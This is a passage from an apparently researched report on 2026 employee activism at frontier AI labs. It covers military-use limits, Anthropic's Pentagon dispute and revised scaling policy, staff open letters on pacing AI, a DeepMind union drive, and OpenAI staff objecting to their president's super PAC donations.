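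Staff did little about the change in public. Business Insider reported that some had posted mocking memes on an internal message board, and the Alphabet Workers Union, which has no bargaining rights, objected. No petition like the one in 2018 seems to have followed. One reason may be that the new wording didn't yet require anybody to build anything, whereas the Maven petitioners were fighting a contract their colleagues were already working on.

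### Anthropic's two limits

A year later, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two of its own limits on the military's use of its Claude models and permit all lawful uses. The limits prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Anthropic had kept both limits since it entered the defence market, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*.

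US agencies can buy data about people from commercial brokers. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say that using an AI system to combine this data into a picture of each person's life would be mass surveillance in practice, and that it is currently legal. A contract for all lawful uses would allow this, but Anthropic's limit would not.

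On Tuesday 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Dario Amodei and gave him until Friday to agree. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if Amodei refused, saying it would let the government compel Anthropic to provide its technology. Amodei refused on Thursday, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. On Friday Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously applied only to foreign companies. The administration cancelled Anthropic's contracts and told military contractors to stop using its products.

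Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. It won the first case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin in California found that the designation before her was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order allows the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but not to punish Anthropic beyond that (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

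Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that both rulings can stand because the cases involve different laws. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, while the one in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The Washington court also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its public statements about AI safety. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only one of the cases to create risks for contractors that rely on Claude.

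On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported it, arguing that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. By late November Anthropic had kept its limits, but it had lost its Pentagon contracts and might still lose the case.

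### The joint letter from Google and OpenAI staff

While Anthropic faced Hegseth's deadline, the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Employees of those two companies signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to continue refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. By writing "continue", the employees could present their request as support for a position their leaders already held.

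People outside Google and OpenAI organised the letter, and about half of the early signers gave their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The others stayed anonymous in public, though the organisers confirmed they were current employees. The Decoder reported an early count, and the blog post *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) gave the fullest breakdown.

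| Count | Google | OpenAI | Total | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early count | 175 | nearly 50 | about 225 | The Decoder |
| Later count | almost 400 | not given | more than 450 | Engadget |
| 28 February 2026 | 573 | 93 | 666 | *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* |
| 10 March 2026 | not given | not given | nearly 900 | Nolan |

In November 2023, 747 OpenAI employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return. The company employed several thousand people by 2026, but only 93 of them had signed that year's letter by 28 February, though they could sign anonymously. The 2023 signers had equity to protect and were under pressure from colleagues. Signing the 2026 letter brought no such personal benefit, so each signature is probably better evidence of conviction.

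More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Decoder. Dean had already spoken up for Anthropic's position. In March he was among more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees who filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, Nolan reported. They signed in a personal capacity and argued mostly that the blacklisting would damage American competitiveness, an argument their employers had little reason to object to. Dean's support did not stop Google from signing its own agreement with the Pentagon the following month.

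### OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

Altman had said that week that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons. He was already negotiating with the Pentagon, and he announced a deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, according to an Atlantic report relayed by Hvylya. In the same account, nearly 100 OpenAI employees backed Anthropic's limits in a letter that emerged hours after his announcement. This is almost certainly the joint letter, which staff had been signing since before the deal, so many of those employees must have signed when they still thought Altman agreed with them.

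OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, quit because of the agreement after a little over a year in the job. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Nolan attributes this to a wide backlash that included a customer boycott of ChatGPT and dissent among staff, and it is impossible to tell how much the staff contributed. The protesters didn't stop the contract, but they may have helped to improve it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that the contract seemed to contain a guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. But OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract, and he warned that other clauses might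 undermine the guarantee.

### Google's agreement and the weaker protest

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement includes a statement that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this statement doesn't bind the Pentagon. Google has no right to veto what the military does. Bullock reads the agreement as also requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that blocks lawful government use. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the terms "shameful".

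Nearly 600 Google employees signed a protest letter when news of the likely deal leaked. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had since gathered around 1,000 signatures. Google's leadership replied in a memo that the company "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to do so.

In 2018, about one Alphabet employee in twenty signed the Project Maven petition. The workforce has more than doubled since then and has been above 180,000 since 2024, so 1,000 signatures come to fewer than one employee in 180. But the researcher said that many staff didn't know about the deal, because Google had never clearly announced it, and that some hadn't heard of the letter. If many people never had the chance to sign, the low count is weaker evidence of staff opinion.

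Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Project Maven, blamed layoffs across the industry for making staff easier to replace and less willing to take risks. Google cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023 alone. She also said the company had learned from Maven and had shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff had used to organise.

Google has also become more willing to fire employees. In April 2024 it fired about 50 workers after sit-ins at its offices against Project Nimbus, a contract to provide cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government. A sit-in is riskier than signing a letter, and Google said the protesters had disrupted work. Still, employees deciding whether to sign a protest letter in 2026 would have remembered the firings.

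There is little evidence that staff changed their minds about military work. Every major competitor except Anthropic had agreed to similar terms by then, and some employees may have come to accept such work as normal or to share Hassabis's view that democracies need it. A Google spokesman said the company had heard from staff both for and against a union, which shows that opinion was divided but not that it had shifted. No one seems to have surveyed Google's staff on the same question in both 2018 and 2026.

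Google's situation had also changed. In 2018 it could drop a contract and lose little except the revenue. In 2026 the government had just blacklisted Anthropic for refusing the same terms, so Google's leaders could tell staff that refusing carried serious legal and business risks. Even a protest as large as the one in 2018 might therefore have failed.

### The union at Google DeepMind

Some of DeepMind's London staff wanted something more permanent than a letter, so they sought union recognition. In April 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at the lab voted 98% in favour of seeking it, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. In May they asked management to recognise that union and another, Unite, as representatives of at least 1,000 people. They also discussed "research strikes", in which researchers would withhold work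 that would significantly improve products like Gemini.

Only DeepMind staff who had already joined the union took part in what several outlets reported as a staff vote to unionise. Google was therefore right to reply that there had been "no vote to unionise", as quoted in Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. The 98% figure is a share of those union members, not of all the lab's staff, and these reports don't give the number of members.

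In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. She had joined in 2023 to work on sending power through electrical grids more efficiently. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, taking sick leave and holiday, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Her farewell letter urged colleagues to "stay human". Some of the tech workers who spoke to the BBC about the military contracts had also recently resigned from DeepMind, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

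After talks about voluntary recognition failed, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body that resolves disputes between employers and unions, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google DeepMind said that it had acted in good faith throughout, according to a WIRED report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The vote had not taken place by 1 December. Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the union would represent 1,200 staff and that the organisers hoped more than half would take part. The ballot would measure opinion better than any of the letters, because staff who disagree or don't care could vote no or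 abstain.

### Backing a leader and a rule at once

Google employees who wanted limits on military use had to oppose their own leadership. Anthropic's leaders were defending such limits against the government, so an employee who wanted limits on autonomous weapons and one who just trusted Amodei would have acted the same way. Anthropic's staff had little reason to publish their own letter about the dispute, and they don't seem to have done so.

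No Anthropic staff are known to have pressed Amodei to give in, which is only weak evidence that they would make a sacrifice for a rule. His refusal put revenue at risk in the year that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, so some staff might have opposed it if they had cared mainly about their equity. But the refusal also won Anthropic admirers while customers were boycotting its largest competitor, so an employee who cared only about money could have supported it too.

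OpenAI is the more informative case because Altman endorsed a limit on autonomous weapons and, within a day, signed an agreement that critics thought too weak to protect it. At least one senior employee resigned, but there was no mass threat to leave like the one that had brought Altman back. Anthropic's staff have never had to choose between Amodei and these two limits, so we don't know what they would do if he abandoned the limits.

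One could argue that staff should lose disputes like these, because an elected government, unlike engineers in London or California, answers to voters for how it uses its army. Altman made a related point when he said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. But the signers only wanted to keep their own work from being used for two particular purposes. They weren't trying to take decisions away from the government, and the Pentagon could still look for other suppliers, as it did when Google left Maven. This kind of refusal would also matter most if a leader or an official tried to use AI to seize power.

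### Whether a rule won by protest lasts

Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance lasted six years and eight months. It had some value in that time, because the Maven protest made the company wary of American defence work for years afterwards, according to Nolan. But the leadership decided both what the pledge meant and how long to keep it. Google signed the $1.2 billion Nimbus contract in 2021, while the pledge was in force. One DeepMind employee told Computer Weekly that leaders had repeatedly assured staff their work was used only for administrative purposes. Staff who doubted this had no independent body to ask.

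In 2018 Google staff had press attention, easy ways to organise and a strong job market. They used this leverage to get a promise from Google's leaders, who could withdraw it once the leverage was gone. A rule that leaders adopt voluntarily isn't necessarily safer. Anthropic's two limits have survived heavy pressure because its leaders want to keep them, but those leaders also loosened the company's safety policy in the same month as the Pentagon dispute.

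The organisers at DeepMind want Google to restore the 2018 pledge. They also want an independent body to oversee ethics and a right for individual employees to refuse projects on moral grounds, neither of which would depend on the continued goodwill of Google's leaders. The right to refuse would be part of a collective agreement that management couldn't rewrite alone. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that British law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions. A right to refuse work probably fits that description better than a ban on military contracts. But it would restrain Google only if many people used it, and managers could still pass the work to staff outside Britain, whom the agreement wouldn't cover.

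## Anthropic's dropped pause pledge and the 2026 staff letter on pacing AI

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy contained a promise to stop training more capable models if the company couldn't make them safe enough. Its leaders then dropped the promise with the board's approval. Some employees had cited it when outsiders asked why they should trust Anthropic, but if any of them opposed the change, they seem to have done so privately.

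### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to putting certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain capability. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 mainly concerns people of modest resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, the company built filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and it activated the safeguards in May 2025, according to Anthropic (2026).

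Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models outgrew its safeguards. Zvi quotes this wording in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, along with an exception from version 2 of the policy. Anthropic "might" lower its own requirements if a competitor had crossed the same threshold without proper safeguards, or was about to. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

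Anthropic gave up its pause pledge when keeping it was about to become much harder. By the company's own account, meeting ASL-3 had been manageable. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of the policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) why the next levels would have been far more difficult. People generally understood those levels to require protecting the company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it) from state-backed hackers. The leadership saw a reasonable chance of building models that would trigger this requirement within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something that slowed the company just as much.

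### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections, but the most demanding safeguards are now industry-wide recommendations that it does not promise to follow alone. It promises to delay only "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, and even that promise depends on what competitors are doing.

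| Situation when safeguards aren't ready | Version 2 | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear evidence that no competitor is close | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| Strong evidence that every close competitor has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic invokes the exception | No promise to pause |

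Under version 2 of its policy, Anthropic would pause by default and could carry on only if a competitor was being reckless. Version 3.0 reversed the default, so Anthropic now carries on and delays only if it has good evidence about its competitors. Labs keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic will often lack that evidence, as it admits in the policy.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are. It calls the goals public targets rather than hard commitments. Staff with regular clearance receive the Risk Reports unredacted. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep them from raising safety concerns. On paper, they are freer to speak and much better informed than OpenAI's staff were in November 2023.

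But the change also weakened the arguments a worried employee could make. Karnofsky writes that most of the old policy's force came from everyone at the company knowing that a goal was public and had the leadership's support, so people resisted anything that endangered it. An engineer who wanted to delay a product launch to fix a leaky filter could once have told her manager that Anthropic might otherwise have to stop training models. Now, in Karnofsky's description, she can warn that the company will be embarrassed, that the leadership will be annoyed and that performance reviews will reflect it. These warnings work only as long as the leadership cares about the goal.

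### The reasons for the change

Anthropic says it had expected to know when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but often it couldn't tell. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either, even after supporting a long laboratory trial. Without proof of high risk, it was unlikely to persuade other companies or a US government that had turned against regulation. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Some safeguards might also be impossible for one company alone. The research organisation RAND judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

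Karnofsky adds that the pledge distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which could be "extremely damaging to the company". He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the threshold or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable decision. An employee with an ambiguous test result will find it easier to be honest if her answer goes into a report than if it stops her colleagues' work for a year.

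This is a good argument against the old pledge, but it is also an argument against letting a company judge its own models. The LessWrong user aysja made that point in the forum's discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic had removed the pressure by removing the consequence, and that the conflict between safety and commercial success would only grow. Karnofsky replied that people often feel pressure not to admit a mistake, and that this doesn't show that a company's governance has failed. But a report that a model is dangerous would still threaten sales, even if it no longer triggered a pause.

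### What the board and the trust did

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. The trust could advise against dropping the pledge but couldn't veto the change. Neither the trust's advice nor the directors' votes are public. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* attributes a remark about no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast" to a board member, but the phrase closely resembles one in Karnofsky's post, so the attribution may be a mistake.

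Anthropic's leadership used the policy's own procedure to drop the pledge, and an employee did much of the work. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody evaded the board. Staff who wanted to keep the pledge would have had to oppose both the chief executive and the directors, unlike OpenAI's staff in November 2023, who had to choose between the two.

Version 3.0 also gave the trust one new power. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a dangerous model largely because competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report containing that argument. The chief executive can't approve it alone. But the trust has no veto over amendments, so the board could remove this power. Anthropic had issued four further versions of the policy by 8 July.

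### How Anthropic's staff responded

Several employees defended the change in public. Karnofsky wrote that he had pushed for it for about a year and was excited about the result. He isn't a typical employee, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. One LessWrong commenter was astonished that people were debating the policy at such length without mentioning how much Karnofsky and Dario Amodei stood to make when the company went public.

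Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the company had misjudged how favourable conditions for policy and coordination would be by 2026, "which is sad", but that the new commitments still had "some heft". Drake Thomas, another employee, was apparently more troubled, though his criticism fell far short of a campaign to restore the pledge. Zvi credits him with the point that there is a reasonably strong moral case against imposing a serious risk of extinction on the planet, whatever competitors do.

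Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, had once told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic would pause were "very clear", and that anyone who doubted it hadn't read the policy. After Anthropic dropped the pledge, he said he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions, and that he had never claimed they wouldn't change. He also said that people should now expect less from such policies, since he had always thought their value depended on governments turning them into law. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

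Habryka says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them, and that some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. He is a long-standing critic of Anthropic, but Hubinger's earlier comments support his account. If he is right, some staff relied on the pledge to justify working there, then accepted its removal without a public fight. Todor Markov had similarly complained that OpenAI's charter reassured idealistic employees without restraining the company.

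No organised opposition to version 3.0, such as a petition, open letter or group resignation, has come to light. The simplest explanation is that most staff who cared about the policy agreed with the reasons for changing it. Even Habryka, who objected to the broken promise, thought the old version was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, given its aims. An employee who shared his view might have felt embarrassed but would have had nothing to demand.

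Employees with equity also had a financial reason to welcome the change, even if they found the argument for it weak, because a long pause would have hurt Anthropic's value just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. This makes the case a poor test of whether staff sided with leadership on principle. Staff could also object inside the company. The rewriting took a year, Karnofsky collected private comments on drafts, and he mentions a "fair amount of discussion", particularly within Anthropic, about whether the new goals would be as powerful as the old commitments.

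Timing probably mattered too. The new policy took effect the day Pete Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum over military use. An employee who publicly objected to the change would have been criticizing Amodei in the same week that the government was threatening him for keeping two other safety rules.

The change also didn't require staff to do anything yet. They had no particular project to refuse, as was the case when Google deleted its pledge on weapons. Staff would face a harder choice if Anthropic wanted to release a model that its own Risk Report described as dangerous.

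Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, announced his resignation on 9 February, two weeks before the new policy, and warned of a world in peril. Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'* reports that many commentators suspected he had left over compromises on safety. He may have known about the coming policy, but nothing public connects his resignation to it.

### Pacing the Frontier

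In July 2026 a much larger group of staff spoke up about slowing AI down, alongside their leaders. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development deliberately. Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems. According to the text in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating this work, and that it is hard to predict how much doing so would speed up progress.

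The signers wanted governments to have the means to arrange a slowdown, but they didn't ask anyone to pause. Those means would presumably include a way to check that a lab in another country was keeping to an agreement.

Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed the letter. So did Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, who had quit within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023. On the first day, 1,134 people signed, 867 by name and 267 anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Reportedly, 394 of the 1,134 came from OpenAI, though this number is less certain than the total. The count reached 1,224 the next day. By 2 August it was 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

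Jasmine Wang, a signer and safety researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, put the number of signers at 1,386. In a post that Zvi quotes, she said she was "guesstimating" that this was 8 to 10% of all frontier-lab employees, which implies a total of between 14,000 and 17,000 people. The percentage depends heavily on who counts as a frontier-lab employee. Her estimate is sensible if it covers only people who work on advanced AI, but the share would be below 1% if it included all of Google's more than 180,000 employees.

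### What signing the letter tested

OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" by the day after it appeared, so staff at either company who signed it were agreeing with their employer. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two years earlier, the four current OpenAI employees who signed the "right to warn" letter all did so anonymously.

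If the figure of 394 is right, four times as many OpenAI employees signed this statement as had signed the letter on military AI by the end of February. The letters covered different subjects, and the organisers of the earlier one had only a few days to collect signatures. But leadership's support must have made people more comfortable signing this statement. It didn't remove every worry, since 267 people signed anonymously. Some of them may have worked at Google or Meta, some may have signed before their companies endorsed the statement, and some may just have disliked publicity.

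Few people signed. Wang estimates that at least nine in ten frontier-lab employees did not, although two of the companies approved. Leadership's approval evidently isn't enough to produce anything like the 97% who signed for Altman in 2023. But nothing would happen to an employee who ignored this statement, so most of those who signed were probably concerned.

The signers' concern doesn't show what they would give up for it. Axios describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma and notes that the signers explicitly accept that no single lab is in a position to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma between two labs, both would prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each does best if it races while the other slows, and worst if it slows alone, so both race. An enforceable agreement would give both labs the outcome they prefer to a race, so an employee can support one without accepting that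 her own company should fall behind.

Anthropic gave much the same justification for dropping its pledge, citing a "collective action problem". Karnofsky disagrees with the company on this point. He doesn't think the prisoner's dilemma fits, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat another lab's pause as an opportunity. Presumably he means that they would rather race than join any slowdown. If so, a voluntary agreement among labs would fail and governments would have to force the unwilling ones to comply, so it makes sense to address the letter to a government.

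The 2026 staff letter doesn't test whether staff would restrain their own leaders. It could have if the signers had promised to stop working on automated AI research until the tools existed, or if Anthropic's employees had used it to demand their company's old pledge back, but neither happened. Still, Amodei and Altman are now publicly associated with the idea that AI development may need to slow down, and staff can cite that in a later dispute with them.

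### Whether staff changed their leaders' minds

The day after the letter appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials, and that doing so was "in everyone's interest". In September OpenAI publicly committed to embedding outside safety auditors in the company. Wang and two colleagues reminded it of that promise after their dismissal. Auditors might find a reason to slow down, but admitting them does not in itself slow development.

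No source shows that staff caused either step. Altman's remarks suggest that he was already talking to the White House before the letter appeared, and OpenAI had influenced the letter's wording. Anthropic's leaders already favored government action before the July letter. In February, they argued in version 3.0 that third parties should judge the safety of every frontier lab's models, ideally through national regulation.

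Staff may still have initiated the letter. One person quoted by Zvi says that Wang and the two colleagues OpenAI dismissed with her were central to it. The three might have proposed it and persuaded their leaders, or the leaders might have welcomed a thousand signatures as support for a position they already held. Probably both happened to some extent. Altman can tell officials that his own researchers want a way to slow down, and because he agrees with them, they can count on being heard.

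### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, six weeks after the letter, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, a protest that cost him money. He had worked on the team that does the first and largest stage of training the company's models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and directed the charge at both, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) explains that he mainly feared AI systems that improve their own capabilities.

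Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Many companies vest nothing until an employee has stayed a year, and then a quarter of a four-year grant at once. The size of Coxon's grant isn't public, but he evidently gave up a payment he could have had by waiting until November.

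Unlike Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI, Coxon had little reason to think he had to give up equity to remain free to criticise his employer. Anthropic had promised not to silence former staff about safety, so he could probably have waited, collected his equity and then published the same post. Leaving early showed that he wasn't protecting a stake in the company, and perhaps that he didn't want to spend another two months training its models.

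The post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Coxon also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). If an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) is accurate, Anthropic's alignment lead, who stayed at the company, echoed his concerns and admitted that Anthropic had no clear solution for aligning such powerful systems.

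Nobody else seems to have left with Coxon, and nobody has shown that his resignation changed a decision at Anthropic. The company could assign his work to someone else on the team. That person would know why he had refused to continue, but would also still be waiting two months, or two years, for her own equity.

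## OpenAI staff and the president's political donations in 2026

In the months before Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI employees objected to the political donations their president, Greg Brockman, was making with his own money. They risked far less than Coxon did, and they got part of what they wanted.

Brockman had quit in support of Altman in 2023 and returned with him. He and his wife Anna promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes restrictive AI regulation, according to the fund. They paid $25 million, and in June 2026 he told staff that he had no plans to give more.

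### What the fund does

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in August 2025 with backing from Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and planned to support AI-friendly politicians of both parties. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that it had received $75.8 million by 30 June 2026. About a third of that came from the Brockmans, and nearly all the rest came from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders.

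The fund campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation or limits on new data centres, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). Its best-known target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. Fearn puts the fund's spending against him at about $8.2 million, while the San Francisco news site Mission Local counted $6 million. Groups that favour AI safeguards spent more than $19 million to help him, but he narrowly lost the primary in June.

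Leading the Future denies that it opposes all regulation and says it wants federal rules. Its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, has campaigned for a national standard in place of separate state laws. An OpenAI employee could reasonably agree with that position, but the methods were harder to defend. A marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI, according to reporting quoted in journalist Garrison Lovely's post for the newsletter Obsolete, *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. Build American AI also admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts on X. Reporters had linked the group to one account that mocked people worried about AI and another that posed as a person with those worries and posted violent messages.

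### Whether the donation was personal

OpenAI has consistently said that Brockman gave the money as a private citizen. In February its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told staff in a memo that the company would not fund super PACs anytime soon. He explained to CNN that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*).

No public record shows OpenAI paying Leading the Future, and both deny that it ever did. But the two were closer than calling Brockman's donations "personal" suggests. Lehane helped set up the fund, though he says he has had no part in running it since. Brockman told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission. In May, Nathan Leamer, who runs the allied group Build American AI, texted a reporter that he had four funders and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the "corporate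 funders all have a say", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" to mean Brockman, without distinguishing him from the company.

Teddy Schleifer, a New York Times reporter quoted by Obsolete, thinks executives donate personally to keep it unclear whether they are acting for the company. The company can then claim the donations when they are useful and disown them when they are embarrassing.

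### From the May meeting to Brockman's message

In the spring, OpenAI employees took their concerns about the fund to Lehane's department. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed him to clarify the company's relationship with the fund, one employee told Transformer.

Employees also said they were disappointed that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger Illinois bill, SB 315. Nobody has shown that staff caused the switch. If they did, it was a bigger win than anything they got from Brockman, because it changed the company's own lobbying.

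On 1 June OpenAI published a statement about the fund, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026), which draws on messages from the company's internal Slack, reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the statement for employees. OpenAI wrote that it did not direct the fund or "have visibility into their operations", and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". The company also criticised groups that disguise who is behind a campaign, but did not say whether Brockman would give more.

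Some staff were still pleased with the company's statement. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with it and disliked much of what he had heard about the fund. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, said employees could now show the statement to congressional staff. But the company had left out Lehane's part in creating the fund.

About ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the fund "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He added that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time", according to the text of the message in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

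Brockman didn't publicly announce that he no longer intended to pay the other $25 million he had pledged to Leading the Future, and the New York Times revealed it only on 30 September. Until then, a politician deciding whether to support an AI safety bill would still have expected the group to receive the money, so the pledge kept some of its power to intimidate.

### The arguments that staff made

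Employees argued that the fund was damaging OpenAI's reputation and that the company would lose recruits as a result, because they could go to Anthropic instead. Leaders could accept both arguments without agreeing with staff about regulation.

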